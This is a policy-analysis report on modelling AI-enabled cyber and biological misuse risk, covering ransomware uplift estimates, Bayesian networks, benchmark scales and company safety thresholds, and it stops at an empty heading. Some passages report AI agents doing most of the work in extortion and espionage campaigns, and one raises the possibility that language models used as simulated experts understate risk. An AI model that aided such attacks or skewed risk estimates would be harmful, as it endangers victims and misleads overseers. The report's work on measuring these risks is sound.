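Murray and colleagues distinguish between checking a risk model against other estimates and checking it against events. Agreement between human and simulated experts is only a check against other estimates. They propose registering predictions before an uplift trial, which would check the model against events.

In the small-company ransomware scenario, for example, the simulated experts expected AI to raise the chance of getting into a network from 60 per cent to 66 per cent at the late-2025 level and to 77 per cent at saturation. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase to 66 per cent, but only about 115 in each to have the same chance of detecting the increase to 77 per cent. Researchers should therefore test the predictions for more capable AI first, as long as a suitable model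 exists.

A trial like this would check the chance of success at one step. It could also show how much time AI saves, which would help analysts estimate the number of attempts. But volunteers in a trial are not deciding whether to turn to crime, and no victim has to pay for recovery, so analysts need data from real attacks to estimate the number of attackers and the damage.

It is hard to tell from such data what caused a change. Attacks might double in a year when companies also released several new models, criminals learned to use the old ones, police arrested some gangs and businesses bought new defences. There is no period in which AI improved and everything else stayed the same. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the abilities of both the best freely available models and the best commercial ones, because criminals use the two in different ways.

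Predicting the pattern of attacks as well as the total would also help. For example, if AI mainly helps attackers exploit software flaws, attacks through flaws should rise faster than attacks with bought passwords, whereas a general crime wave would raise both.

Murray and colleagues make one prediction that real data could test. They expect each gang to carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data once AI saturates BountyBench, with an increase large enough for threat-intelligence companies to notice. Using the simulated experts' most likely values, a gang in the small-company scenario would go from about 13 successful attacks a year to about 33.

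### What the ransomware figures of 2026 can settle

Several companies count the victims that gangs name on their websites. The table uses figures from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Check Point Research. The counts for the third quarter of 2026 come from Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) and Hinton.

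| Counted by | Period | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point | First quarter of 2024 | 977 |
| Check Point | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2,416 |
| Check Point | First quarter of 2026 | 2,122 |
| Check Point | Third quarter of 2026 | 2,830 |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 2,760 |
| Comparitech | Third quarter of 2026 | 2,627 |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 6,256 |

Check Point's count more than doubled between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026. The small-company model estimates roughly twice as many successful attacks with late-2025 AI as without it. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity does not confirm the model's estimate.

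The model covers one narrow scenario, with about 130 successful attacks a year at the baseline and nearly 600 at saturation. Check Point's figure for early 2026 corresponds to about 8,500 victims a year, counting victims of all sizes and all routes of attack. Even if the model were exactly right, the full increase of about 470 attacks would add less than 6 per cent to that total, which is smaller than the normal change from one quarter to the next.

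The counts also depend on how many victims pay, because gangs mostly use these websites to put pressure on victims who refuse. If the share who pay fell from 50 to 21 per cent everywhere, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, the share who refuse would rise from 50 to 79 per cent. The lists would then grow by nearly 60 per cent even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Rivalry between gangs could also explain the rise. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) describes two leading gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, changing their tactics to outdo each other. AI could be helping them compete, but rivalry could increase attacks without it. The websites usually identify the brand of ransomware and not the small gangs that rent it, so it is hard to use them to check the prediction about attacks per gang.

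Ransom payments fell 8 per cent to $820 million in 2025 while the number of victims rose by half, according to figures from the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* adds that Chainalysis has raised its figure for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million, and that the total for 2025 may eventually pass $900 million, which would turn the fall into a small rise.

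Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware model against the old figure for payments recorded in 2024. The revised figure widens the gap between their estimate and the recorded payments from about $200 million to nearly $300 million, which suggests that the baseline may be too low.

Payments are only a small part of the damage, and a few very large losses can dominate the total. In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom among Coveware's cases rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. The 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in damage, according to The Record. That is about 25 times the annual harm in the small-company baseline, so one attack like it could hide any effect of AI on a year's losses.

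Evidence about how attackers get in is more specific, but mixed. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that exploited internet-facing services accounted for 28 per cent of Beazley Security's cases with a known entry route in the third quarter, twice the share of the previous quarter. Attackers use this route in the small-company scenario, and its share would probably rise if AI were making flaws easier to find and exploit. But the figure covers only one company's cases in one quarter, and Coveware saw the use of software flaws decline in the second quarter.

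Some of the most lucrative attacks involved little hacking. The large payments that raised Coveware's average came mainly from law firms, which a group called Silent Ransom deceived by telephone. Some of its members also entered offices posing as IT staff. Coveware expects the wider campaign to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026). Cybench and BountyBench measure none of the skills these attackers used.

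The 2026 figures are good enough to count against an extreme prediction, such as a tenfold rise in ransomware by the autumn. They can't distinguish a modest effect of AI from none, and they are even less useful for testing the estimates for saturation. The published BountyBench results are too old to show whether the condition for Murray and colleagues' prediction has been met. Criminals have also had little time to use the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed its first full simulated attack only in April 2026, and Verizon's 2026 report relies on data from 2025.

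Data from large technology companies could provide a better test. Murray and colleagues suggest that Google, Microsoft and Amazon face enough attacks to notice changes in the number of attempts or the success rate at a particular step. Unlike the gangs' websites, the companies' records include failed attacks. If the companies published these figures each quarter by type of attack and entry route, analysts could compare individual parameters with real attacks instead of inferring them from a total that also depends on many other factors.

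## Combining many estimates into one risk figure

Better records of real attacks would improve the estimates of individual parameters, but an analyst would still have to combine them into an estimate of annual harm. Each parameter has a best guess and a range, and experts often disagree about both. Murray and colleagues combine the estimates with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. In their cyber models, arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the parameters, and from the parameters to total annual harm.

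### From expert ranges to a distribution

The parts of an attack can combine in three ways. Suppose a deceptive email gets an attacker into a company in 20 per cent of attempts and a software flaw does so in 10 per cent.

| Link | When it applies | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attack needs both to work | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28% |
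| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 17%, if 70% of attackers choose email |

A CHOICE link suits cases where trying a second route would expose the attacker. For example, a gang could smuggle data out in disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but it may not be able to switch between them. The analyst also needs to know how many attackers choose each route.

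Murray and colleagues then turn each expert's range into a curve that shows how likely each value is. For probabilities, they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed towards either end. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a variant called PERT, which has a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. A computer adjusts each curve until it matches the expert's stated range and confidence.

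The computer then repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, at the benchmark level in question.
3. It multiplies the values to get one possible figure for expected annual harm.

This table shows three invented draws for the three-step attack from earlier in the report.

| Expert | Attackers | Attempts each | Entry, spread, theft | Damage per success | Annual harm |
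|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 9 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 | $150,000 | $4.7 million |
| B | 150 | 12 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 | $250,000 | $44.6 million |
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 | $200,000 | $10 million |

Sorting thousands of these results from lowest to highest gives the distribution of annual harm. Even with three draws, the average (almost $20 million) is higher than the middle value ($10 million) because Expert B's high estimates multiply together.

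### When parameters move together

As in the example of expert and novice criminals, multiplying averages gives the wrong result when parameters are correlated. Suppose criminals are equally likely to make 1,000 attempts with a 5 per cent success rate or 2,000 attempts with a 10 per cent success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 1,500, by the average success rate, 7.5 per cent, gives 112.5 successes. But the two cases produce 50 and 200 successes, so the true average is 125.

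Drawing the two parameters independently would also produce combinations that exist in neither world, such as 2,000 attempts at 5 per cent.

| Method | Possible numbers of successes | Average | Chance of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each world together | 50 or 200 | 125 | 50% |
| Draw each parameter separately | 50, 100, 100 or 200 | 112.5 | 25% |

The estimated average is only 10 per cent too low, but the estimated chance of the worst outcome is half the true value. The error in the average grows as more parameters move together. For example, if each success causes $100,000 of damage in the first world and $300,000 in the second, the true average is $32.5 million, while multiplying the averages gives $22.5 million.

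Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If companies respond to more attacks by improving their defences, the two worlds might be 1,000 attempts with a 10 per cent success rate and 2,000 attempts with a 5 per cent success rate. Both have 100 successes, but multiplying the average number of attempts (1,500) by the average success rate (7.5 per cent) gives 112.5.

Murray and colleagues' method captures some of this dependence. If the worlds differ because AI is more capable in the second, the method accounts for the difference by drawing every parameter at the same benchmark level. If they instead reflect the beliefs of a cautious expert and a worried one, using one expert's answers at a time keeps each expert's estimates together. The estimates also allow for links between neighbouring steps, because Murray and colleagues ask for each step's chance of success given success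 at the previous step.

However, once the computer has picked an expert and a benchmark level, it draws each parameter separately. An expert may be unsure how many criminals will learn to use AI well, and if many do, both the number of attempts and the success rate will be high. Separate draws don't preserve that connection. They also leave out the way a high success rate makes crime more profitable and so attracts more gangs.

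A modeller could add a node for the common cause, such as the attackers' skill, with arrows to every parameter it affects. Where the cause is unclear, the modeller could instead use a copula, a formula that makes several parameters tend to rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity. In their report on the 2026 workshop, Jackson and colleagues write that assuming independence is "rarely justified", but they also explain why modellers do it. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, ten have 45, and the 13 in the small-company ransomware model have 78. Experts would have to estimate many of these correlations with hardly any data, and the added uncertainty could outweigh the benefit of including them.

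Adding one or two common causes seems a better compromise than estimating 78 correlations. The best candidates are probably the share of criminals who use AI well and the strength of companies' defences, since each affects several parameters.

### Rare, enormous losses

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are rare but large enough to account for much of the average. The sampling method handles fat-tailed losses badly because the curves describe experts' uncertainty about an average, not how much losses vary from year to year.

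In the earlier example, there is a 1 per cent annual chance of a $1 billion disaster. If an expert is certain of both figures, the distribution of expected annual loss is a single spike at $10 million. It would show no chance of an expected loss above $100 million, although the annual chance of an actual loss above $100 million is 1 per cent.

The output can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but not the claim that next year's damage has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion. The second claim would require another round of sampling inside each draw, to simulate how many attacks happen that year and what each one costs. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

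When the tail is fat, the estimated average can also be too low if experts think mainly of typical attacks. For example, if an attack usually costs $800,000 but one in a thousand costs $2.5 billion, roughly as much as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the average is $3.3 million, about four times the typical cost. PERT curves add to the problem because no draw can exceed their fixed upper limit.

In the small-company scenario, the human experts' combined estimates had heavier tails for more capable AI. The simulated experts' estimates did not follow this pattern, and their tails were lightest for the AI of late 2025. The other eight scenarios use only simulated experts, so they may understate the chance of extreme harm most for the strongest AI models.

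Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four main quantities contributes to the uncertainty in the total. All four contributed to a similar degree, so even excellent research on one of them would probably leave most of that uncertainty in place.

### One testing error, many wrong parameters

Every parameter linked to a benchmark depends on the same few test results, so under-elicitation leads the analyst to base all of these estimates on scores that are too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error would matter more than any other parameter if a risk model included it.

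Suppose tests place a new model at the late-2025 level, but there is a 20 per cent chance that better testing would have placed it at saturation. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the expected recovery cost is (0.8 × $190 million) + (0.2 × $445 million), or $241 million. The one-in-five chance of $445 million may matter more to a decision-maker than the increase in the average. If the testing errors were independent, the eight benchmark-dependent parameters behind this cost would all shift together less than three times in a million.

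An analyst can already represent this uncertainty in the Bayesian network by giving the benchmark score's node a probability for each level, instead of fixing the score at one level. But Cybench and BountyBench have separate nodes, and poor tools would probably lower a model's score on both. The network therefore also needs a node for the quality of the testing, with arrows to both scores.

All nine cyber models rely on the same two benchmarks, so adding more scenarios would not average out the error. An organisation that added up the models' results would underestimate the harm in most of them at once.

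### Why each parameter has one benchmark

Linking each parameter to only one benchmark discards evidence, but each extra benchmark multiplies the number of questions by five. In the ransomware study, the experts gave 50 answers per round, five for each of the ten parameters. That number would have risen to 250 with two benchmarks per parameter and 1,250 with three.

The choice of benchmark may not matter much for probabilities. Murray and colleagues gave simulated experts the same AI models' results on Cybench and BountyBench, and the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This comparison tested only consistency, so the simulated experts could have been wrong by the same amount both times. It also provides little evidence about estimates of the number of attackers or the damage.

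### One scale for many tests

Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, offers a way to estimate the underlying ability that Murray and colleagues would like to use instead of separate scores. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain who solved what. In its simplest form, the Rasch model:

*chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

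A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73 per cent if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 per cent if it is one unit below.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies this approach to security. Eleven AI agents each attempted 250 tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77 per cent for the top group, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61 per cent for the middle group and 42 per cent for the lowest. The strongest agent had a less than 50 per cent chance of success on 66 tasks, so the benchmark can still measure improvement in better models. It focuses on defence, so analysts would have to check how well it reflects attackers' work.

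This approach would avoid two problems with the current method. It would not require a model to solve tasks in order of difficulty, because an unexpected failure would lower the model's estimated ability only slightly. It would also take repeated attempts into account, so a model that succeeds three times in ten would get a lower ability estimate than one that succeeds nine times in ten.

Analysts can use the same idea to combine different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a method that places many benchmarks on one scale, so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. If a risk model used such a scale, experts would answer five questions per parameter, however many benchmarks contributed. Developers could also replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one without consulting the experts again,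 provided enough models had been tested on both.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these categories is specifically about cyber-attacks or biology. A model's score could therefore rise because it improved at mathematics, even if it became little more useful to a ransomware gang.

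*Messier* (2026) estimates abilities from results on individual tasks, so researchers can build a more specialised scale by choosing tasks from one field. Its general ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's, and its rankings for programming and mathematics agreed with Epoch's about as well. This is good evidence that different collections of tests can rank models similarly. Researchers would still need trials or records of attacks to test whether the ranking predicts anything about crime.

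Experts would also need to know what a score on the scale means, because they cannot judge from an ability score of 1.2 alone how much a model would help a criminal. *BRIDGE* (2026) addresses this by linking task difficulty to the time people need to complete the tasks. An analyst could then ask experts how much a criminal would gain from a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a specialist eight hours.

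Test results may depend on more than one ability, which is the harder problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. One ability explained 47 per cent of the variation, and three explained 77 per cent. The figures for hacking could be different, but a model that is excellent at finding software flaws may well be mediocre at deceiving people. If a parameter depended on three abilities with five levels each, experts would again have to give 125 answers. The practical solution is probably to link each parameter to one ability, such as exploiting flaws or persuasion, and to measure each ability with several tests.

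Item response models also assume that, for an AI model of a given ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. BountyBench is a likely example, because its 40 flaws come from only 25 software systems, and a model that understands one system has an advantage on every flaw in it. Treating these tasks as independent would make the estimated ability look more precise than it is.

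The ability estimate has its own margin of error, which can be much larger for some models than for others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses estimated abilities to track the price of AI services, accounts for this error by repeating its calculations for many plausible values of each ability. A risk model could do the same by drawing a value for the ability first and then drawing all the parameters that depend on it. Uncertainty about the test results would then shift those parameters together.

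### Networks that accept other evidence

A shared ability scale uses only test results, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks that also use red-teaming results, threat intelligence and expert opinion. New evidence from any source updates the nodes it bears on and the nodes connected to them, including possible causes. For example, a rise in successful phishing would raise the estimated probability that AI-written emails have improved.

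An analyst can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert estimates that 40 per cent of attempts at a step succeed, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten observations, four successes and six failures. A trial then finds 12 successes in 40 attempts. Together these make 16 successes in 50, or 32 per cent. If the expert had been more confident and the analyst had used a weight of 40, the result would have been 35 per cent.

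This works well because the expert and the trial are estimating the same thing. If the evidence were results from forty hacking puzzles, an analyst would have to decide how much each puzzle should count, because the puzzles differ from attacks on real companies. Reports from security companies should also be discounted, since Jackson and colleagues point out that such reports may exaggerate a threat to create demand. Jackson and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out the exact procedure for combining sources, and that this should be among the first things they investigate. Until they do, the inference gap will remain in the weights that analysts choose.

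Larger networks also need many more numbers. If a node depends on four others with three possible states each, the analyst must supply a separate set of probabilities for each of 81 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. They can show that better defences reduce successful attacks, or that successful attacks lead to better defences, but showing both requires an extension, such as separate nodes for each month.

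### Asking for the total directly

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether multiplying so many estimates is worthwhile. He expects experts to do better if they get a detailed description of a new AI model and directly estimate the annual damage to expect. He thinks the advantage is greatest when the experts know more about the model than its benchmark scores, which he considers uninformative about the impact of a model like Mythos Preview.

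He mainly argues that the risk models leave out considerations that could each change the answer greatly. If attacks become very profitable, their number may rise sharply. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Attackers may run out of easy targets, while defenders use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, though perhaps not quickly enough. An expert can take all of this into account when estimating the total, but not when estimating the chance that an attacker moves between two machines.

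The SaferAI researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. They also cite older studies in which dividing a question into parts gave better estimates, though they accept that these may not apply to AI. Even with narrow questions, experts often interpreted the same words differently. The researchers worry that with a broad question, each expert would imagine a different scenario without saying so. They also want defenders to be able to set priorities based on which parameters the risk comes from, which a single total would not show.

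Roger doesn't think agreement on narrow questions is much of an advantage. If experts agree about every parameter but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the parameters, and the risk model hides that disagreement. The authors answer that some of the disagreement may come from misunderstandings, which narrow questions help to remove. But they concede that averaging over different interpretations might make a broad estimate more accurate, and that they haven't tested this.

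Roger is right that precise inputs cannot make up for an important omission from a model. If companies halve the success rate of attacks by improving their defences, a risk model that assumes fixed defences will give twice the true figure, however carefully experts estimated the rest. But experts who estimate the total directly may not allow for such effects correctly either. The biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey made direct estimates, and their answers seemed inconsistent even for two simple scenarios.

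SaferAI makes a good case that its method is easier to check and more useful for finding weak points, but it has not shown that its totals are more accurate. Its breakdown of where the risk comes from also depends on the structure of the model. For example, if a sharp rise in profits would double the number of gangs, a model without that link will attribute too little of the risk to the number of gangs.

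A fair comparison would randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or the parameters, give both groups the same information, and score their estimates against outcomes measured later. An uplift trial that simulates a whole attack would be a quick first test. One group would predict the overall success rate, and the other would predict the success rate at each step. But a trial has no profits to attract new gangs and no companies buying better defences, so it would leave out the effects that Roger considers most important. To test those effects, the experts would have to predict real attacks and losses over a year or more, for many types of attack, because a single accurate forecast could be luck.

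A third group could estimate the parameters, see the total they imply and then revise that total. SaferAI's researchers hope to do something similar by using direct estimates to find unrealistic parts of their models, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. This seems the best method for now. If an expert's parameters imply $400 million of damage but the expert expects $100 million, asking why the figures differ may reveal that the model omits a defence or assumes an implausible number of gangs.

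### Open problems from the 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 specialists who did not agree on the best structure for a risk model. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks make different assumptions, so results from teams that use different structures are hard to compare. Shared building blocks, such as cybersecurity's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, would make comparison easier, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons.

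Several participants doubted that more detailed models would help while data are so poor, because a detailed model can look accurate when it mostly reflects guesses. A set of scenarios also always leaves some attacks out, so its total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. There is no agreed test for when a set is large enough. This matters more for deciding whether a risk is acceptable than for comparing two defences.

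Participants also discussed how to represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other. A modeller could include a defender's likely response, or simulate many attackers and defenders who adapt over time, but both approaches need more parameters. The alternative is to keep risk models simple and update them often, whenever a much stronger AI model appears or new evidence contradicts an assumption. Modellers would then have to record the evidence behind each assumption and check it regularly, and participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

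There was more agreement that the field should use several risk models instead of looking for one correct model. Two models might give very different totals but show the same one of three defences helping most, which could be enough for a company choosing between those defences. Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI risk models have no comparable record of predictions to base the weights on. Similar findings from several models would also be weak evidence if the models all relied on the same benchmark results, since one testing error could distort every estimate.

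The lack of a record also makes validation difficult. Analysts can check whether a result changes a lot when they adjust one input, or whether the same parameters stay important when different experts answer. A risk model that fails these checks is unreliable, but one that passes can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore list partial validation as a priority, which means designing experiments that test one component at a time. They also call for benchmarks built for specific attack scenarios, and for studies of how well simulated experts perform in different fields. Using language models to estimate the risk from language models is somewhat circular, which could become a serious problem if future models have a reason to understate the risk.

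Other problems are institutional. Some participants thought AI developers should build the first risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. The report recommends that no organisation audit a developer to which it also sells services. Publishing a full model could help attackers, so participants favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report a risk before they have a remedy. One proposal was for an international body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to compare independent models and summarise them for governments. Participants noted that governments have pressed the climate panel to be cautious, and AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to put the same pressure on the new body.

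## Using indicators to set limits on AI models

Before a company can use an estimate of expected harm to decide whether to release a model, someone has to decide how much harm is too much. A risk threshold sets that limit directly, for example as a maximum annual chance of losses above a certain size. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has to act, usually by adding safeguards. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, and Jackson and colleagues note that many describe the ability only in words. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such thresholds mainly reflect whether harm is possible and often leave out external factors that affect its likelihood, such as the threat landscape.

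To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, an analyst has to know the baseline, how harm rises with the indicator, and how well safeguards keep attackers from using the model. In the invented example of 100 criminals, an AI model that improved entry to networks added $4 million of harm a year, and one that also doubled the number of attempts added $18 million. If a regulator tolerated an extra $5 million a year, a company could release the weaker model without safeguards, but it could release the stronger one only if safeguards prevented about 72 per cent of the extra harm. If the number of criminals doubled, the weaker model would add $8 million and exceed the limit, although its test score would be the same.

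Many policies depend on how much a model adds to existing risk, so the choice of baseline matters too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI threshold for biology that compares a model with the tools of 2021, and a Google DeepMind threshold for cyber-attacks that compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. The same model could therefore be judged to add more risk under one policy than under another.

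### Pairing indicators with safeguards

Campos and colleagues want companies to write these conditions down in advance. A company states its risk tolerance and then uses a risk model to pair each indicator level with a required level of safeguards. Once it has fixed any two of the tolerance, the indicator level and the safeguard level, the risk model determines the third. If the company can't reach the required safeguards, it must pause development.

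The tolerance should ideally combine a probability with a severity. Where severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues would accept a description of a scenario with a numerical probability, such as a 10 per cent annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the figure, as aviation regulators do. American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

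They give one worked pairing, which they describe as fictional:

| Part of the scheme | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage |
| Indicator level | 60% on Cybench |
| Required safeguard | Security level 3, on a scale of protection against theft of the model |

(The paper has "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) This rule would require level 3 security for Claude Mythos Preview but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved a little over half of Cybench. However, protection against theft does not stop a criminal who pays for ordinary access, so a pairing for misuse would also need an indicator of how often users get past the model's restrictions.

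Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before training, because strong security takes a long time to build. Developers can use trends from earlier models to predict which indicator levels a new model will reach. They should then test the model repeatedly during training and after release, since better tools can increase a finished model's abilities.

Safeguards can also change after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results hardly changed in a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model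 answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. Neither change necessarily increased the risk, but a company that measured its safeguards only at launch would be relying on outdated figures.

### What companies and the EU require

The table summarises three companies' thresholds for misuse. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions are those that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company | Biological weapons | Cyber-attacks |
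|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons; ability to replace the rare experts needed for novel ones | None since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": meaningful help for novices with known threats. "Critical": help for experts with novel threats, or doing the whole process alone | "High": automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. "Critical": doing so against many hardened critical systems, or devising and carrying out novel attacks |
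| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a risk threshold, but it includes no figure. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm (thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) but attaches no probability to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* therefore gives OpenAI 0 per cent for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI also chooses some test results in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold.

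Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed by Anthropic as current in December, takes a more flexible approach. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument and wants third parties to judge.

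The original policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company probably made a new decision to pause, rather than pausing automatically because a published threshold had been reached.

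Anthropic still considers cyber ability, even though it has no cyber threshold. Its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains that this was the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards like those of the company's most capable models, because its hacking ability was comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore matched safeguards to ability, but without stating a risk tolerance.

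The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce systemic risks. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code prioritises four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Signatories have to model each risk, using scenarios of how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity, though the estimate may be qualitative. They also have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code asks companies to define these tiers by capability and lets them add risk estimates. A company could therefore build a risk model and still base its tiers on capability alone.

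### The critique of cyber thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues argued that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence. They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that a company can tell when it is approaching one. Amazon's threshold, for example, covers "material uplift" that would let a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable flaws and automate attacks on them. Amazon describes this attacker as having an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, but it doesn't explain how much uplift is material. Microsoft's threshold similarly refers to "meaningful uplift". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had acknowledged cyber risk without setting any threshold.

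Thresholds that depend on the attacker's skill may also become outdated. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. Later that year, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. When a model does most of the work, its user's skill matters much less than these policies assume.

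### How test results became a biology decision

In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier. Anthropic had considered several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses disqualifying for the novel-weapons threshold, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. It based its decision on this judgment rather than on an estimate of expected harm, and gave the model the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

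The decision therefore relied heavily on the earlier one, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". In November, the company also placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Gradual progress could also be a problem, because five models might each be only modestly better than the one before, yet the fifth could be far more dangerous than the first. Comparing every new model with the same older one would make such a change easier to notice.

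The threshold has also changed. In April 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but argued that a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about. The July threshold instead covers models that could do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the year's policy changes.

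The new wording is better because it identifies the obstacle that AI would remove. But Anthropic changed the threshold after its models had arguably crossed it, and a limit that a company can rewrite at that point offers little protection. A stated risk tolerance would let outsiders see whether the company had accepted more risk or just described the same risk more accurately, though it wouldn't prevent such a change.

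Numerical triggers are hard to apply when test results are imprecise. Anthropic had earlier treated a doubling of experts' scores in its uplift trials as a warning sign. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. The difference between 1.97 and 2 was probably much smaller than the margin of error.

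### A common threshold for cyber-attacks

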